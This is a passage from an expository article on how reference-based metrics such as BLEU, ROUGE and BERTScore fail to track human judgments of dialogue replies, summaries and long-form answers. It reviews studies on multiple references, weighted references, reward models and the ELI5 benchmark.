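With five types, this is 20% for one reference, 59% for four and 83% for eight. Each new reference adds less than the one before. The first adds 20 percentage points, the fourth 10 and the eighth 4.

The model leaves out a great deal, including the fact that some types of reply are more common than others. If 60% of good replies belong to one type and 10% to each of four others, a single reference covers a good reply 40% of the time and eight references cover it 83% of the time. Nearly all the uncovered replies belong to the four rarer types, so a small set of references puts unusual replies at a disadvantage. References may also not be independent. One person trying to write four different replies will repeat a type less often than four strangers would, which improves coverage.

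The model also assumes that a metric detects a match whenever a reference has the same type as the reply, even if the words differ. And it considers only good replies, though bad replies can resemble a reference too, and more references give them more chances to do so.

### Five references on DailyDialog

Gupta and colleagues used DailyDialog, a collection of written conversations about everyday matters. They cut the 1,000 conversations in its test set at each turn, which gave 6,740 unfinished conversations. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write four different replies to each one, making five references with the original reply. In a check on 100 conversations, other workers judged 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals.

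The researchers then took 100 conversations and gathered five replies to each, one from a person and one from each of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots, the Dual Encoder and HRED, had also appeared in the 2016 study. The others were Seq2Seq, a simpler network that composes replies, and CVAE, which is designed to produce more varied replies. Five workers rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. To score a reply, the researchers compared it with each reference separately and kept the highest score. The table shows how well the scores of individual replies correlated with the ratings.

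| Metric | Spearman, one reference | Spearman, five references | Pearson, one reference | Pearson, five references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Embedding average | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Greedy matching | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
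| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Every metric improved. BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with the human ratings went from undetectable to clear but weak, accounting for only about 4% of the variation in the human ranking. The improvement in the embedding scores fits the argument that similar vectors cannot make up for a reference with the wrong content.

### A request for the check

One of the test conversations consists of a single line, "Excuse me. Check please." A chatbot replied, "Sure, I'll grab it and be right with you", and the raters gave this an average of 5 out of 5. The original reference was "Ok, how was everything?" Against that reference the reply had a BLEU-2 score of 0.03, and even this came from punctuation. The two texts have only a comma in common. The published figure of 0.0275 results from counting that comma among the reply's twelve tokens (words, parts of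 words and punctuation marks) and letting smoothing put 0.1 in place of the zero matches among its eleven bigrams:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}\cdot\frac{0.1}{11}} = 0.0275$$

The workers' replies included "I'll get it right away" and "I'll be right back with it". With all five references, BLEU-2 rose to 0.33, METEOR from 0.05 to 0.34 and vector extrema from 0.55 to 0.87. The BLEU-2 score comes from "I'll be right back with it", which shares seven tokens, including the final full stop, and two bigrams with the reply. One of those bigrams is just "I'll", which the scoring software splits into two tokens.

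The improvement is real, but it depends on very ordinary words. If a chatbot had answered, "I'll be right back with the police," its reply would score zero against the original reference before smoothing but 0.70 with the new references, more than twice the score of the reply that people rated 5. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that extra references generally raise the scores of all replies, including dull ones. Extra references help only to the extent that good replies gain more than bad ones.

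### Averages for whole systems

Gupta and colleagues also compared average scores with average ratings for the four chatbots and the human replies. For both BLEU-2 and METEOR, the correlation was near zero or very weak with one reference and higher with five references. But with only five systems, a Pearson correlation must reach 0.88 to be significant, and one of the five is the human replies, which any useful metric should rank first.

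The average scores over the whole test set show where the improvement lies:

| Metric and references | Dual Encoder | Seq2Seq | HRED | CVAE | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2, one | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.060 | 0.066 | 0.051 |
| BLEU-2, several | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.164 |
| Vector extrema, several | 0.471 | 0.619 | 0.598 | 0.572 | 0.613 |

With one reference, people rank fourth out of five on BLEU-2. A person's good reply may share few words with another person's, while chatbots of that time favoured common words, which are likely to appear in any reference. With several references, people rank first by a wide margin, but the three chatbots that compose their own replies still score very close together, and HRED and CVAE swap ranks.

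The paper concludes that evaluation with several references consistently ranks human replies above the chatbots' replies. Its own results for vector extrema and greedy matching contradict this, because Seq2Seq scores slightly higher than people on both. Using several references did make BLEU better at telling people from chatbots. But developers usually need to know which of two chatbots is better, and the results are much less encouraging on that question.

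### Why the gains level off

When Gupta and colleagues varied the number of references, the Pearson correlations rose sharply until there were three to five references, rose slowly until about seven, and levelled off at around eight. The researchers took this to mean that four to eight references cover the possible replies well enough.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *REAM#*, used many more references, taking up to 200 replies per message from Chinese social media sites. Five people rated fourteen chatbot replies to each message. The researchers computed the correlation between metric scores and human ratings across the fourteen replies to each message, then averaged the results over 500 messages, so differences between easy and hard messages could not affect them. BLEU and BERTScore both used the best match among the references.

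| References | BLEU, Pearson | BERTScore, Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.340 | 0.355 |
| 5 | 0.379 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0.402 | 0.404 |
| 20 | 0.409 | 0.408 |
| 40 | 0.425 | 0.431 |

Going from ten references to forty added less than 0.03 to either correlation. BERTScore, which should cope much better with differences in wording, did little better than BLEU with any number of references.

The curve can flatten even when the references miss many good replies. If half of the good replies belong to a few common types and the rest are each unique, ten references will cover most of the common types, and the next thirty will add almost nothing. Unusual but excellent replies would still get low scores.

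Noise in the ratings cannot explain such low correlations. The raters in the DailyDialog study had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.43. If that is roughly the correlation between two raters, a perfect metric could have a correlation of almost 0.9 with the average of five raters. The best result in the study was 0.29.

A more plausible explanation is that overlap is a poor way to compare a reply even with a suitable reference. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) made this easier to check by testing metrics on a very simple task. Annotators wrote five more replies to each of 19,071 conversations from DailyDialog. The test was whether the metrics could distinguish these five good replies from five drawn at random from other conversations. Each good reply was scored against the other four. Annotators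 checked 500 of the random replies and judged 95% irrelevant, so there was little doubt about the right answers.

With four references instead of one, BLEU-1's correlation with the right answers rose from 0.26 to 0.41 and BERTScore's from 0.29 to 0.39. The embedding average stayed at 0.23. Even with the best cutoff the researchers found on separate data, BLEU-1 classified only about 69% of the replies correctly, where guessing would give 50%. RUBER, a trained model that compares the reply with the conversation, got 78% right. DEB, which the researchers trained on 727 million Reddit exchanges, got 88%.

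Those trained models used the message that the reply was supposed to answer, which gave them information that no number of references can supply. But they also made mistakes when the irrelevant replies borrowed words from the conversation, and DEB's accuracy fell to 67%. In a conversation about doing push-ups, for instance, an annotator wrote "Push up the window and look out for a minute" as a deliberately bad reply.

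### Combining the references

How a metric combines its references also matters. Standard BLEU pools them, so a reply can match n-grams from different references. Suppose the references are "Sure, I love films" and "No, I hate films". The reply "Sure, I hate films" contradicts itself, but each of its words and bigrams occurs in at least one reference, so its BLEU-2 score is a perfect 1 if punctuation is ignored. Its best score against a single reference is 0.71, which is still too high but lower than the 1 given to a sensible reply that matches a reference exactly.

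When Gao and colleagues added up to ten good references, the best-match version of BLEU improved but standard BLEU did not. They suspected this was because BLEU was designed for totals over a whole test set. Mixed matches like the one above may also have contributed. Sai and colleagues found no such disadvantage in their simpler test, where BLEU-2's correlation was 0.40 with pooling and 0.36 with the best match. Random replies from other conversations probably rarely combine pieces of good answers, so pooling does less harm there.

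Either method goes wrong if the references are bad. If "I don't know" is one of them, a chatbot that answers "I don't know" gets a perfect score. Gao and colleagues started with five good references and added five replies that were written for other messages. The correlations fell as the number of bad references grew.

### References that cost points

A bad reference can still be useful if the metric penalizes replies that resemble it. *ΔBLEU* (Galley, Brockett and colleagues, 2015) adapts BLEU to do this by giving each reference a weight between −1 and +1 based on human ratings.

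The references came from a collection of 29 million Twitter exchanges. The researchers selected exchanges with highly rated replies, searched for others with a similar message and reply, and took up to fifteen further replies from those. Five people rated how well each reply suited its new conversation. The researchers preferred this to asking people to write replies, which they considered questionable for a task as subjective as conversation.

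Let h be the chatbot's reply to message i, let r be its references with weights w, and let #(h, r) be the clipped count of an n-gram g in both texts. ΔBLEU's precision is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_i \sum_g \max_{j:\,g \in r_{ij}} \{ w_{ij} \cdot \#_g(h_i, r_{ij}) \}}{\sum_i \sum_g \max_j \{ w_{ij} \cdot \#_g(h_i) \}}$$

Each n-gram in the reply gets the weight of the highest-weighted reference that contains it, and this weight can be negative. The denominator is the score the reply would get if every n-gram matched the highest-weighted reference. If all the weights are 1, the formula gives ordinary BLEU.

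In one conversation from the paper, someone tells a friend that two cousins got excited because they mistook the friend for Rihanna, and the friend replies that they can imagine the cousins' disappointment. The references include "yes. luckily, the whole thing feels very much of the past now", with a weight of 0.8, and "the weather in russia is very cool", with a weight of −0.7. Suppose a chatbot replies, "The weather is very cool." All five words occur in the six references the paper prints for this conversation, so ordinary BLEU gives the reply a unigram precision of 1. In ΔBLEU, "the" and "very" add 0.8 each because the good reference also contains them, and "is" adds 0.6 from another reference. But "weather" and "cool" occur only in the bad reference and subtract 0.7 each. The total is 0.8 out of a possible 4, a precision of 0.2.

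To test the metric, the researchers used seven systems, one of which picked replies at random. They took batches of 100 replies to the same messages from two systems and checked whether the difference in average score followed the difference in average rating. All the metrics used single words and bigrams. These are the Spearman correlations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| References | BLEU | ΔBLEU |
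|---|---|---|
| One | 0.260 (0.178 to 0.337) | 0.280 (0.199 to 0.357) |
| Only those with a weight of at least 0.6 | 0.343 (0.265 to 0.416) | 0.405 (0.331 to 0.474) |
| All | 0.318 (0.239 to 0.392) | 0.484 (0.415 to 0.546) |

Adding the weaker references may have hurt BLEU slightly, although the intervals overlap so much that this could be chance. Adding them clearly improved ΔBLEU. Most of that gain came from grading the references rather than from the penalties, because few references had negative weights and the researchers found that those weights made little difference.

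The 0.484 is not directly comparable with the 0.21 that BLEU-2 reached on DailyDialog, because the 0.484 comes from averages over 100 replies, and the paper's results show that the correlations grow with batch size. ΔBLEU may therefore work reasonably well for comparing two systems but poorly for scoring a single reply.

The bad references also need to be plausible mistakes. Sai and colleagues tried ΔBLEU on their data with the random replies as negative references, each with a weight of −1. Its correlation with the right answers was 0.29, compared with 0.41 for BLEU-1. The borrowed Twitter replies had answered similar messages, so they were examples of plausible mistakes. A reply from an unrelated conversation contains words that have nothing to do with any mistake, and a good reply may lose points for using one of them.

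### Good replies unlike the reference

Most studies mix replies that resemble the reference with replies that don't. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space with Next Sentence Prediction*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023) set out to test metrics on the second group, where the one-to-many problem is worst. They took 600 chatbot replies from DailyDialog and from PersonaChat, where each speaker plays an assigned character. All 600 had a BLEU-1 score below 0.2 against their single reference. Three people rated how appropriate and coherent the replies were, and they rated 400 as good, so treating low overlap as a sign of failure would have been wrong for two thirds of the replies.

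In one case, someone asks, "Do you like the outdoors?" and the chatbot answers, "I do. I love to hike." The reference includes a mention of hiking with dogs and a question about what the other person does for fun. People gave the chatbot's answer 5 out of 5. On the same scale, its BLEU score was 1.25 and its BERTScore was 1.66.

The overall correlations were inconsistent:

| Metric | DailyDialog, Pearson | PersonaChat, Pearson |
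|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| METEOR | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Vector extrema | −0.36 | −0.10 |
| BERTScore | 0.26 | 0.03 |

The DailyDialog results are surprisingly good, given that the selection had removed every reply with much overlap. Apparently the few remaining shared words still carried some information. On PersonaChat they carried none, and higher BLEU scores went with slightly lower ratings. The paper describes an even split between the two sources, but the published p-values would fit about 470 replies from DailyDialog and 190 from PersonaChat, so the PersonaChat results are probably less precise than an even split would suggest.

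The researchers also tested the 200 replies with the highest BLEU-1 scores, and no overlap score correlated significantly with the ratings there either. This is weaker evidence against the metrics than it seems, because people had rated all 200 replies as good, which left few differences for any metric to detect. High overlap may well have been a reliable sign of quality in this set, even though it could not rank the good replies.

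Shi and colleagues tried to get more out of a single reference with RADE, a model that reads the conversation, the reference and the reply, and learns to predict human ratings for both the reference and the reply. A reply can therefore score as well as the reference without resembling it. On three sets of conversations, RADE's Pearson correlations with human ratings were between 0.47 and 0.86, while BLEU-2's were between 0.06 and 0.20. The comparison favours RADE because its final round of training used ratings from the same collection. Before that round, its correlations were between 0.39 and 0.65, still well above BLEU-2's.

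### The cost of more references

Writing references for a large test set takes a lot of work. Four extra replies for each of the 6,740 DailyDialog contexts make 26,960 replies. Sai and colleagues needed more than 95,000, which a second group of annotators verified, and they say collecting every relevant reply would be prohibitively expensive. Rated references can take even more work. Collecting five ratings for each of fifteen borrowed replies to ΔBLEU's 2,114 test messages would take about 159,000 judgments, more than the roughly 126,000 the same team collected to rate the chatbots themselves.

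Extra references are easier to justify for a small test set that a team uses many times. Four extra references for each of 100 conversations are 400 short texts. Having five people rate one chatbot on the same conversations takes 500 judgments, and each new chatbot requires another 500, whereas the references can be reused. But the ratings measure what the developer wants to know, and the overlap scores track it only loosely. Some researchers save money by having a model write the extra replies, as *DRE* (2025) did with GPT-4, or by using the many replies to a question on Reddit.

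With a fixed budget, it also helps to collect more references for prompts that have more possible answers. Gupta and colleagues suggest collecting more for "What did you do yesterday?" than for "Would you like to dance?". One could estimate how many a prompt needs by measuring how much people's replies differ in a small sample. *What Comes Next?* (2023) measured such differences in words, sentence structure and meaning, and found that text generators of the time varied more than people in conversation and storytelling but less in translation. A chatbot's reply that matches none of the references may therefore be a legitimate alternative, or it may be outside the range of what people would say.

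People who evaluate machine translation also choose between more references and better ones, although their extra references mainly add different wording. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) found that using up to seven references per segment helped all the metrics tested, and that better references also raised the metrics' correlations with human judgments. The paper treats the choice as how to spend a given budget.

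The number of references needed can grow very quickly for longer answers. In the earlier model with five equally likely types, eight references cover a good reply 83% of the time. If an answer has three parts, and the writer chooses freely among five kinds of content for each, there are 125 combinations, and eight references include the right one only 6% of the time. Reaching 83% again would take about 220 references. With two parts it would take 44, and each further part multiplies the number by roughly five.

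A metric can give partial credit, so it doesn't need a reference that matches the whole answer. If it pools the eight references, it will find the right content for 83% of the parts of a good answer, as it did for the short reply. But it will also accept an answer whose first part matches one reference and whose second part matches another, even if the two parts contradict each other. Using only the best single reference avoids most such mixtures, but on average that reference matches just 55% of the parts of a good answer.

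## Summaries that people prefer to the reference

Extra references help when a good response differs from the first reference in content or wording. They don't help when the response is better than all of them. An overlap score is highest when the response copies the reference, so a response that improves on the reference can't score higher than a copy of it. If s(y, r) is the similarity between a response y and a reference r, then

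$$s(y, r) \le s(r, r) \quad \text{for every } y$$

no matter how good y is. The quality of the reference therefore sets a ceiling on the quality that the score can recognize.

As a crude illustration, suppose that quality is a single number, that the reference has a quality of 5, and that a metric measures only distance from the reference. The metric correctly ranks two responses with qualities of 2 and 4. But with qualities of 4 and 7, it gives the worse response the higher score because 4 is closer to 5. Such a metric works while systems are worse than their references and starts to fail once they become better. Summarization is a good place to look for this effect because researchers have asked people to compare model summaries directly with the references.

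### A poor reference for a news article

CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles for testing summarizers, uses the two news sites' bullet-point highlights as its references. One article reports that TransIP, a Dutch firm, hired two pole-dancing robots to attract people to an event in London. The reference mentions neither the firm nor the event. It begins, "Robots are made out of old car parts and have CCTV cameras as heads," then names the artist who made them and the show he made them for.

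For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labelers to rate this reference and several other summaries of the article on a scale from 1 to 7. The ROUGE-L scores in the table use β = 1, ignore punctuation and capitalization, and treat each summary as a single sequence of words.

| Summary | Rating | Words | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
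| The reference itself | 3 | 25 | 25 | 1.00 |
| Model trained on CNN/DailyMail references | 4 | 26 | 10 | 0.39 |
| T5, a larger model trained on the same references | 7 | 60 | 13 | 0.31 |
| Model with no training in summarization | 5 | 13 | 2 | 0.11 |
| First three sentences of the article | 7 | 54 | 3 | 0.08 |

The untrained model wrote, "A Dutch firm has hired pole dancing robots for an event in London." This gives the news, but only "robots" and "for" match the reference in order, so the score is 2 × 2/(25 + 13), or 0.11. The model in the second row also leaves out the event, but it repeats the details about the car parts and the show, and its score is more than three times as high. T5 gets a good rating and a fairly good score because it covers both the event and the construction of the robots.

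This reference was unusually bad, but the problem is common in the collection. On average, labelers gave the references 5.54 and the first three sentences of the article 6.23. Part of the difference comes from length, since the three sentences were about 50% longer, but they would still have scored an estimated 5.68 at the length of the references. In 20 of the 143 cases the researchers sampled, labelers had rated the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference, while the reference won by a similar margin in 7. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point, often because the highlights were meant for readers who had already seen the headline, and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article.

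### Reddit posts and their authors' summaries

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts for their main experiment. People who write long posts there often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and these summaries served as the references. The researchers kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Roughly two thirds were about relationships.

Labelers saw two summaries of the same post and chose the better one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices. It reads a post x and a summary y and gives a score r(x, y), and training minimizes

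$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big)$$

averaged over the comparisons. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that people will prefer the first summary. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a summarizer to write summaries with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

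A summarizer with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, beat the human reference in 61% of comparisons. A model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate the references won 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback won about 65% after the researchers adjusted for the greater length of its summaries, which lowered its win rate by about 5 percentage points. Labelers who rated summaries individually gave the top score of 7 to 45% of this model's summaries and 23% of the references.

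The ROUGE scores did not reliably reflect this improvement, which the labelers saw clearly. With the sampling setting used in the human evaluations, the models trained on human feedback scored slightly lower than those trained to imitate the references. When the researchers made the sampling more random, the order reversed.

### Agreement with the labelers

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often ROUGE and other metrics gave the higher score to the summary a labeler preferred. Both summaries in each comparison came from the same model, so a metric could not do well just by scoring the better model's summaries higher. "Copying" in the table is a simple metric based on the sequences of word pairs that a summary shares with the original text, and it does not use the reference.

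| Source of both summaries | ROUGE | Length | Copying | 6.7B reward model | Another labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B model trained on references, Reddit | 57.7% | 54.4% | 58.0% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B model trained on references, Reddit | 56.9% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B model trained on feedback, Reddit | 49.9% | 55.8% | 52.7% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B model trained on references, CNN/DailyMail | 55.2% | 62.4% | 49.6% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

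On summaries from the models trained on references, ROUGE predicted people's preferences better than chance. But on Reddit, comparing a summary with the human-written reference using ROUGE worked no better than measuring how much the summary copied from the post. On news articles, choosing the longer summary worked better than ROUGE.

For the model trained on feedback, ROUGE fell to chance. This looks like the ceiling at work, because people usually preferred that model's summaries to the references. But the comparisons were also harder, and labelers agreed with each other only 60.4% of the time. Suppose that each labeler independently picks the better summary with probability a. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

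$$\text{agreement} = a^2 + (1-a)^2$$

Labelers agreed with each other on 70.8% of the easier comparisons and 60.4% of the harder ones, which implies that a perfect metric would agree with a single labeler about 82% and 73% of the time, respectively. On the easier comparisons, ROUGE scored 6.9 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 32. The same share on the harder ones would have put it at about 55%, but it reached only 49.9%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The greater difficulty therefore probably explains only part of the drop. This estimate is rough because the labelers' agreement of 60.4% has a standard error of almost 6 points.

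The reward model also detected a kind of error that overlap scores tend to miss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the model gave the original a higher score 97% of the time. But it had faults, including a bias towards longer summaries.

### Choosing the best of many summaries

Developers may also want to use a metric to improve a system, and Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE for this with a method called best-of-N. They generated N summaries of a post with the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on references, then kept the one with the highest score. They tried values of N up to 2,048 and asked labelers to compare the chosen summaries with the references. Choosing by ROUGE requires a reference for every post, so it wouldn't work on new posts. But the test favors ROUGE, because ROUGE uses a human-written summary that the reward model isn't given.

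Selecting by ROUGE improved quality less than selecting by any of the reward models, and the improvement ended sooner. With larger N, the summaries got worse. If metric scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the metric picks the better of two summaries with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

For this model's summaries, ROUGE's agreement of 57.7% corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, and the reward model's 70.8% to 0.61. The highest of eight scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight summaries would therefore raise quality by 0.34 standard deviations with ROUGE and 0.87 with the reward model. These are probably underestimates, because they treat a single labeler's noisy choice as the truth, but they show why finding good summaries would take longer with ROUGE.

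A constant correlation between ROUGE and quality would make quality keep rising with N, but the summaries eventually got worse, so the relation must have broken down among those with the highest ROUGE scores. One plausible reason is that avoiding irrelevant summaries is enough to improve the score at first, but after that the top score goes to whichever summary happens to share the most phrases with the reference. If N grew without limit, selection by ROUGE would eventually return the reference word for word, which could only tie with it, whereas selection by a reward model could return a better summary.

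Reward models can also fail when optimized too hard. When the researchers overtrained a summarizer against an earlier reward model, people preferred its summaries less often, and eventually higher rewards went with worse summaries, some of which ended in "pls halp". But optimizing against the reward model improved summaries more than optimizing against an overlap score did before quality began to fall.

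### GPT-3 and news summaries in 2022

Two years later, *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) found an even larger conflict between ROUGE scores and human preferences. It compared GPT-3, prompted only for a summary of a certain length, with two models trained on standard reference summaries, BRIO and T0. BRIO had the best published results on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence references. T0 was trained on many tasks, including summarization on these two datasets.

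For each of 100 recent CNN articles and 100 BBC articles, three people chose the best and worst of the three summaries. They could choose more than one, and the researchers did not define quality for them. The table shows how often a majority chose each system, next to its ROUGE-L score out of 100.

| System | ROUGE-L, CNN | Best, CNN | Worst, CNN | ROUGE-L, XSum | Best, BBC | Worst, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
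| BRIO | 31.4 | 36% | 24% | 41.0 | 20% | 56% |
| T0 | 28.5 | 8% | 67% | 35.8 | 30% | 29% |
| GPT-3 | 24.7 | 58% | 9% | 20.6 | 57% | 15% |

On BBC articles, BRIO had the highest ROUGE-L score, but people most often chose it as the worst. BLEU and BERTScore also ranked GPT-3 last on both collections. Researchers had generally trusted ROUGE when the gap between systems was 5 points or more, but BRIO was ahead of GPT-3 by almost 7 points on CNN and 20 on XSum.

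XSum's references help explain the result. Its creators removed the first sentence of each article and used it as the summary of the rest. A model trained on such pairs learns to write an opening sentence even when the rest of the article lacks the facts for it. People who chose BRIO as the worst often mentioned false or misleading information, even though Goyal and colleagues had already replaced its most obvious failures, which affected about 30% of the articles.

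Training on a collection's references also raises a model's score on that collection. T0 scored between 4 and 15 points higher than GPT-3 on the three collections T0 had trained on. On Newsroom, which was not in T0's training data, GPT-3 scored slightly higher, 22.2 to 21.4. Much of T0's lead may therefore come from learning the style of the references.

The study is weaker evidence for the ceiling than the Reddit experiment. People never compared GPT-3's summaries with the references, so the low scores may mean only that GPT-3 wrote in a different style. The ROUGE scores also come from older articles than the human judgments, for which the researchers chose newer articles that GPT-3 could not have seen in training. People also disagreed about which summaries were best, and all three chose GPT-3's for fewer than 30% of the articles.

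### Comparing a summary with the post

The models that Stiennon and colleagues trained are obsolete, but researchers still use the human judgments from their Reddit study. *SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested similarity metrics on 64,832 of the study's comparisons. In 58.0% of them, ROUGE gave the higher score to the summary that people preferred, nearly the same rate as in the original study.

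However, the two figures measure different things. Goel and colleagues compared each summary with the source post, not with a reference, so their ROUGE result is closest to the "copying" score in the earlier table and cannot show whether references are good or bad. Testing against the references would have been difficult with this data anyway. According to Stiennon and colleagues' published counts, one of the two summaries was the human reference in about 28,000 of the comparisons, and it would have matched itself perfectly.

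Embeddings did much better than word overlap. The best embedding model agreed with people 71.4% of the time, and the other four between 66.8% and 70.2%. Labelers agreed with each other about 72% of the time in the reward models' training data, which contains nearly the same comparisons. An embedding model not trained on these preferences therefore came close to the agreement between two people when given the post. This doesn't mean that it matches the reward model, whose 62% to 71% agreement came from harder comparisons between two summaries by the same model.

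Goel and colleagues also report how the metrics correlate with people's ratings of individual summaries, but they convert each correlation r to a score of (r + 1)/2, so a score of 0.5 means zero correlation. For overall quality, ROUGE's score of 0.562 is a correlation of only 0.12, and the best embedding model's 0.694 is a correlation of 0.39.

Comparing a summary with the post instead of the reference removes the ceiling set by a poor reference, but a copy of the post would then score highest, even though it is not a summary. The 48-token limit on the Reddit summaries made this a minor problem, since a summary that short can resemble a long post only by covering what the post is about.

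### How much better references can help

Replacing poor references with better ones can help. The review *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the original references of news datasets with summaries by freelance writers. This improved ROUGE-L's correlation with ratings of faithfulness, meaning how well a summary sticks to the facts of the article. One would expect this if many of the original references contained information missing from the articles.

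Good references can still rate about as well as summaries from fairly recent models. For *References Matter* (2025), three students rated summaries of 48 documents. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, each summarized the documents, and people following detailed guidelines wrote five summaries of each one. The paper concludes that the models typically received higher ratings than people, but its averages are close. Across four models and four qualities, the models scored higher in nine of the sixteen comparisons, lower in six, and the same in one. Claude's average for relevance was 4.26 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for people. The ceiling was therefore much less of a problem here than on CNN/DailyMail, although newer models may write better summaries.

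Even so, the metrics had little or no correlation with the ratings of the models' summaries. A good reference is still only one of many good summaries. When the researchers scored human summaries against other human summaries of the same document, ROUGE-L averaged only 25 to 29 out of 100 on the three collections they tested. They also ranked systems repeatedly using different sets of human references. With one reference per document, ROUGE and BLEU each gave rankings that agreed only weakly or moderately across sets, and some pairs of rankings were negatively correlated. The choice of reference writer could therefore decide which model ranked higher. ROUGE still appeared in 79% of the recent summarization papers that *References Matter* surveyed.

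Overlap scores should work better on summaries than on chat. The source text determines which facts a summary may contain, and a length limit forces writers to focus on the main ones. This probably explains why ROUGE still beat chance on most of the Reddit comparisons. Good answers to a request for advice or a story can vary far more. A better reference in chat, such as an answer from a strong model, can raise the highest quality that the score can reward, but it doesn't make other good answers resemble it.

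## Long factual answers: Reddit explanations and medical questions

A question like "How do jellyfish live without a brain?" comes with no source text to limit what an answer may contain. Long answers cause two further problems for overlap scores. Any two long passages of English share many words, even when they are about different subjects. And one wrong word barely lowers the score, even when the error makes medical advice dangerous.

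### Four pieces of advice about a burn

Suppose a doctor writes this reference for someone with a burned hand: "Cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes. Do not put ice on it. Cover it loosely with cling film and see a doctor if it blisters." The table shows how four made-up answers score against this reference, with the same settings as in the film example.

| Answer | Good advice? | Longest common subsequence | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
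|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference without the word "not" | no | 27 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| The reference with "2 minutes" instead of "20 minutes" | no | 27 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Hold it beneath a cool tap for twenty minutes, skip the ice, wrap it in plastic film, and get medical help if blisters form. | yes | 9 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Bake the bread for 40 minutes. Do not open the oven. Cover it with a cloth and let it cool before you cut it. | no | 10 | 0.38 | 0 |

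Without "not", the answer tells the patient to put ice on the burn, but it still has 27 of the reference's 28 words in the right order. Leaving one word out of a reference of n words always gives

$$F = \frac{2(n-1)}{2n-1}$$

For a reference of 200 words this is 0.997. A longer answer makes more claims that could be wrong, yet each mistake costs less.

The answer about the cool tap gives the same advice as the doctor in different words, but it scores slightly lower than the instructions for baking bread. The bread instructions match the reference on "the", "for", "minutes", "do", "not", "cover", "it", "with", "and" and a second "it". Such matches add up in longer texts. If two 200-word answers each contain "the" ten times, or 5% of their words, those matches alone guarantee a ROUGE-L of at least 0.05.

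Embedding scores can miss small factual errors too. *The Inadequacy of Automatic Evaluation Metrics in Question Answering* (da Rocha Junqueira and Moreira, 2026) cites earlier findings that BERTScore can give a high score to a translation that says Tuesday instead of Monday. BERTScore can also fail to treat "5ft 11in" and "1.80 metres" as the same height.

### Random answers on Reddit in 2021

The bread example is invented, but real benchmark scores showed the same weakness. On the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", people ask for simple explanations on any subject. Researchers turned its questions and answers into ELI5, a dataset for testing systems that write paragraph-long answers. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that reached the top of the public ELI5 leaderboard, then checked whether its ROUGE-L score was a meaningful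 measure of answer quality.

They compared the system with two methods that aren't meant to answer the question. One repeats the question five times, and the other returns a random answer from the training data. The table also includes RAG and BART + DPR, two existing systems that look up documents before writing an answer. Each question had 12 human answers on average, and the score, out of 100, is for the best match among them. The human answers to the test questions were secret.

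| Answer | ROUGE-L, validation questions | ROUGE-L, test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random answer to another question | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| The question, five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| The researchers' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Longest human answer | 21.2 | – |
| Best-scoring human answer | 26.2 | – |

Repeating the question scored higher than RAG on both sets of questions and higher than BART + DPR on one of them. Even the human answer with the highest ROUGE-L score was only 10 points above a random answer, so all meaningful differences between systems have to fit within that range.

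The system also scored higher than the longest human answer, but volunteers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%. The rest were ties. Volunteers said afterwards that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually went off topic.

The comparison is a little unfair to the human answers. The longest answer is scored against shorter references, which lowers its precision. People on Reddit can also read the earlier answers and may deliberately add something new, so their answers probably overlap less than independent ones would. Neither point explains why repeating the question should score higher than a system's attempt to answer it.

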